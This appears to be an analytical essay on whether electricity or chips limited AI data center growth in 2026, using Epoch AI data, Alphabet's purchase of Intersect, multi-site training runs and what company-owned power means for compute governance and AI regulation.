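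Companies have also planned much more capacity than they have built. Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, was due to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but in April 2026 only 0.3 GW was operating, all of it in Abilene, Texas. Six other US sites were under construction. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* reports that the Abilene campus has both a grid connection and a new gas plant. The site in Shackelford County, Texas, is expected to run entirely off the grid, with up to 1.4 GW of gas generators, so it can open on schedule only if those generators arrive on time.

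Some delays do involve power, such as the long waits in Northern Virginia. But xAI got around its weak grid connection in Memphis by using its own turbines, and other developers have moved to states where they can connect sooner. Epoch's site data record only when computing capacity appears, so they don't show whether a missing transformer or a late shipment of chips delayed it.

### Chips as the scarcer input

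China shows that plentiful electricity is not enough to expand AI computing quickly. Fortune (2025) quoted the technology analyst Rui Ma, who had just toured China's AI centers and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem." Yet Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's estimate. If Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 77,000, slightly less than Google's Papillion site had in August 2024. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

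American companies can buy Nvidia's chips freely, so Horinger cannot show what limits them. The memory market is better evidence. In 2024 Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks in chip production: advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Manufacturers were making more of this memory largely by making less of the ordinary kind. By December 2026 the market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 as a result.

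AI chips also remained scarce. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for them as still exceeding supply. If power alone were limiting companies, they would have little reason to compete this hard for chips they could not switch on. Some may be stockpiling chips for sites that will get power later, and a power shortage makes the newest, most efficient chips more valuable. Still, the simplest reading is that chips limited the industry's total growth in 2026, while power influenced where companies built and how quickly each site opened.

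Finance is another possible limit. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. But in a case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### Spreading a training run over many sites

Linking data centers is a way around a local power shortage. In October 2025, Epoch's Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov outlined a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen sites. Each would need about 830 MW on average, slightly less than the largest site had in November 2026.

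The sites would have to exchange results after every training step, which takes longer the farther apart they are. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI considered data centers joined by an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. Signals would travel for about 110 milliseconds in each exchange, allowing roughly 240 million steps in 300 days. Epoch calculated that this would be enough for a run of about 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the size of the run it expected in 2030.

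The amount of data exchanged is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each exchange would take about five seconds through a single modern network switch. That would cap a 300-day run at about 3e28 FLOP, well short of the 2e29 that Epoch projected for 2030. But developers can install more switches and fiber, and Epoch expected the connections available by 2030 to support runs of between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP. It thought the extra equipment would cost little compared with the chips.

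Distance is therefore unlikely to rule out such a run, although it would still need 10 GW in total. Companies were still expanding individual campuses in 2026, as Sevilla and Troynikov had expected.

### Two readings of Alphabet's purchase

Alphabet would have had reason to buy Intersect whether electricity was truly scarce or the shortage was one that money could relieve. The low price is consistent with both explanations, because a cheap input can delay an expensive project. Avoiding even one year's delay to a large data center could reasonably be worth $4.75 billion.

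Alphabet's purchase offers a little more evidence. The projects were already under contract to Google, so the purchase added nothing to the national supply of power. It gave Google control over the developer, its staff and its places in the queue for grid connections. Caroline Golin remarked that a company can now secure an option on US power only by owning it. This suggests that contracts had become unreliable, which is a sign of scarcity. But Amazon and Microsoft kept expanding without buying a developer, which suggests that there were other ways to deal with the scarcity.

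Google had also expanded without Intersect. Epoch AI's June 2026 data list 17 Google campuses, and neither of Intersect's two sites is among them. By then, 13 of the 17 had a combined capacity of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Goodnight would be the largest of the 17 when complete.

Intersect's announced sites are small compared with what Google will need. Broadcom, which makes TPU chips with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch projects the same amount of computing for all of Goodnight, which is designed for about 1 GW. At Goodnight's ratio of power to computing, one quarter's shipments need about twice the 510 MW that wind and solar at the two Intersect sites might average, though some of these chips may not go to Google's own data centers.

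It is too early to tell whether Intersect gets data centers running sooner, because no data center at an Intersect site is known to be running yet. Once some are, they can be compared with Google's grid-connected ones.

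## What does company-owned power mean for governing AI computing?

A company that owns its power plants depends less on utilities, so governments lose some of the information and control that utilities could have given them. The loss is modest, because large sites remain easy to see and still need permits. As of December 2026, none of the main US proposals to regulate advanced AI is built around electricity.

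### Why chips are easier to control than electricity

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by monitoring or controlling the chips and data centers it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are a better point of control than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can easily copy and share. They base this on four properties of chips, which electricity only partly shares:

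| Property | AI chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power | Yes. Plants, substations and cooling equipment are visible from above |
| Excludable | Yes. Sellers can refuse a buyer and governments can ban exports | Partly. A utility can refuse service, but a company can build its own plant |
| Quantifiable | Yes. Regulators can count chips and calculate what they can do | Partly. Meters measure energy, but not the computing done with it |
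| Made by few firms | Yes. A handful dominate design, manufacturing and the most advanced chipmaking machines | No. Many companies generate power, in many ways |

Among power equipment, gas turbines come closest to chips in how concentrated their supply is, with three manufacturers making most of the large ones. But a developer who cannot get a turbine can use solar panels, batteries or smaller engines instead, and restricting turbines would also hurt every other electricity user.

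Sastry and colleagues think governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets resources and how fast the field moves, and enforce rules. Electricity is most useful for the first of these.

### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers is good evidence of how much anyone can learn without a company's cooperation. In November 2025 it covered 13 US sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of capacity. The estimate for 3 December was 46 percent, but the 90 percent confidence interval ran from 30 to 79 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

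Epoch finds most sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It then looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. The size and number of the cooling units show roughly how much heat the building can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can use. If Epoch doesn't know which chips are inside, it infers them from what the owner has recently bought.

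Estimating a data center's power capacity from its cooling equipment can work very well. Epoch counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Nebraska and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch thinks 80 percent of its estimates of computing power capacity fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its model once gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. The method is also harder to apply to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

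Permit applications provide some of the missing information. Backup diesel generators and gas turbines normally need air quality permits, and the applications often include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, so an on-site gas plant can add to the public record of a data center. Solar farms need less paperwork, but one the size of Quantum is hard to hide because it covers several square miles.

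Regulators could also watch for construction of the largest sites. Epoch found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to 1 GW, so regulators would usually have at least a year to act.

Outsiders often cannot tell who is using a site, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the details are often secret. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Many data centers under 100 MW may go unnoticed, though together they could hold a lot of computing.

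A utility's meter can show how much electricity a site uses. Epoch AI estimates that this averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Detailed readings might also give some evidence of whether a site is training a model, because the chips in a training run pause together to exchange results, which makes their power use swing. At a co-located site, however, the meter at the grid connection records only the difference between what the data center uses and what its plants produce, and batteries can smooth out the swings. Data on the site's electricity use is probably the main information that governments lose when a developer supplies its own power. They could get it back by requiring a separate meter on the data center.

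### Why megawatts are a poor legal threshold

AI laws usually set their thresholds in FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". A draft US bill written by Anthropic also uses 1e25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this threshold would eventually cover start-ups far smaller than the frontier companies.

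A threshold in megawatts would go out of date even faster. On the H100 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1, a 1e26 FLOP training run lasting 100 days would need about 49 MW. With the chips and 8-bit numbers that Epoch expected by 2030, it would need about 7 MW. A regulator would have to cut the threshold by a factor of seven in six years to keep catching the same runs. If the threshold stayed at 50 MW, a developer in 2030 could use 7e26 FLOP in 100 days without crossing it, or three times as much by training for 300 days.

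Better algorithms add to the problem because they let developers build equally capable models with fewer FLOP. Sastry and colleagues list progress in both algorithms and hardware among the limits of compute governance. Algorithmic progress weakens both FLOP and power thresholds, while hardware progress weakens only power thresholds.

Power is more useful for deciding which sites to inspect. A regulator could look more closely at any campus above a certain size, using other methods to find out what its chips are used for. Sastry and colleagues suggest two suitable methods: requiring cloud companies and AI developers to report large training runs, and monitoring chip use in ways that protect customers' privacy.

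### Which reviews a Texas site still faces

Texas requires less of power developers than many states do. A private company generally doesn't need state approval for where it builds a plant, and counties have almost no power to zone land. The main reviews are those by the grid operator, ERCOT, and the state's air regulator, and those under SB 6, a 2025 state law for users seeking 75 MW or more from the grid.

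Under SB 6, a large user that asks to connect to the grid must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls its site, and disclose any similar request in Texas that might lead it to drop this one. Users that connect after 2025 must also accept cuts to their supply in a grid emergency. A separate part of the law covers data centers that take power directly from an existing plant, since this can leave less for everyone else. It applies only to plants already registered as stand-alone generators in September 2025. Intersect's Quantum and Meitner projects were not operating then, so it should not cover them.

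Going off the grid removes more of these reviews than owning the plants does:

| Review | Co-located site on the ERCOT grid | Site with no grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's studies of the data center and its plants | Yes | No |
| SB 6 fees, disclosures and emergency cuts | Yes, from 75 MW | No |
| Air permits for gas turbines and diesel generators | Yes | Yes |
| County zoning | Generally no | Generally no |
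| County tax breaks, if the developer wants them | Yes | Yes |

Tax breaks give counties some leverage, and the agreements can be informative. Epoch used one to research the Goodnight data center.

Alphabet's ownership of Intersect doesn't change which reviews the power plants face, but it does remove an outside supplier. A government could shut down a data center that runs on grid power by ordering the utility to disconnect it. If the data center had its own plants, the government would have to cut off the gas or order the developer to stop. But Epoch finds that these sites almost always join the grid eventually, which brings them under ERCOT's rules.

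ERCOT also struggles to tell which projects are real. It received 519 requests to connect large users in the two years to May 2026, compared with 24 the year before, according to *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they're going* (Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford, 2026). The projects could need almost 439 GW, about a third of all US generating capacity, with 90 percent of that for data centers. ERCOT's board voted around the start of June to change how it reviews these requests, partly to get a more realistic forecast. Until the speculative requests are gone, the queue is a poor guide to where companies will train large models.

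### New rules for large electricity users

In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Six operators responded between 13 and 19 November (Gayed, 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*). ERCOT was not one of them, because its grid lies largely outside FERC's authority. SPP, another operator, serves part of the Texas Panhandle, so the rules for Meitner depend on which grid it joins.

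PJM proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer costs, and rules for users that bring their own generating capacity. ISO New England would apply its process to sites with peak demand of at least 50 MW, starting in June 2027 (Headwaters Wire, *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers*, 2026). Users without guaranteed service would face cuts when the wholesale price passed $250 per megawatt-hour.

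These rules could make it more attractive for a developer to own power plants. PJM had earlier wanted to cut supply to large users that did not have matching new generation, which would have favored companies that brought their own. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC would therefore be unlikely to let a grid operator disconnect a data center because of the model being trained there.

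Some of the new rules single out computing. In November, PJM and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, sent FERC separate proposals on "computational loads" (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposals address the risk that large data centers can destabilize the grid by suddenly switching to backup power, whatever their computing is used for.

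In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data center proposals for a year after residents opposed a large project. Developers can challenge local decisions in court. When Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone land for a data center that same year, the developer and landowners sued, and the township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. The site later became part of OpenAI's Stargate project. Although the township had not imposed a moratorium, the case shows how hard it can be for a small government to resist a wealthy developer. Local opposition is mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and a moratorium can delay any data center, whether it trains AI or stores photographs.

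### Proposals to slow AI directly

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and pacing the frontier more generally. None of the five would limit electricity. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips.

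The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Chips are the obvious input to limit. Electricity might also count, but the provision does not name it, and a cap on power, like any other threshold in megawatts, would allow more computing as chips improve.

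Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Some developers build quickly enough that they could start and finish a gigawatt campus within those 18 months. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, also focus on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones.

### Whether a power shortage is a welcome brake

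A shortage of electricity has some appeal for people who think AI is advancing too fast. It could give researchers more time to work on safety and governments more time to pass laws. It also needs no treaty or inspectors, and a company can't evade it by misreporting its training runs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion, because he expects a power shortage to push the largest clusters abroad, where a host government could seize the chips or help someone steal the models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, likewise lists governance among the benefits of keeping the most advanced data centers in the United States.

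The largest AI clusters have so far stayed in the United States. Every past and projected record-holder on Epoch's June 2026 list is there, and developers short of power have mostly moved to other US states. Epoch's database covers mostly US sites, so it could miss some movement abroad, but a foreign campus bigger than Colossus 2 would be hard to overlook.

Moving a cluster abroad would free the developer from American permits and grid rules, but the United States could still refuse to export the chips. Export controls are imperfect, and Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 Congress was investigating whether Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Once chips are running in another country, its government has physical control of them. Aschenbrenner's warning is therefore strongest if Washington allows the exports, which it might well do for a friendly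 government with plenty of electricity.

The effect on China is also disputed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less advanced models to learn from and fewer secrets to steal. Their argument is about deliberate regulation, and would apply to a power shortage only if American companies slowed down instead of building elsewhere.

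Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating when developers in a country build AI above a specified level of capability. A government that paced AI development could limit only the riskiest models, exempt safety research and medicine, and lift the limit once developers had shown that their safeguards worked. A power shortage affects all of these uses, and it favors companies rich enough to buy their own plants, as Alphabet did. It also ends when enough turbines and transmission lines are in place, regardless of progress on safety. If companies had stockpiled chips during the shortage, computing could then grow very quickly.

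Someone can consistently want AI development to slow down and want the United States to build more power plants. They would prefer a limit that governments can adjust to one set by an electricity shortage, and would want the largest clusters to be in a country where that adjustable limit applies.
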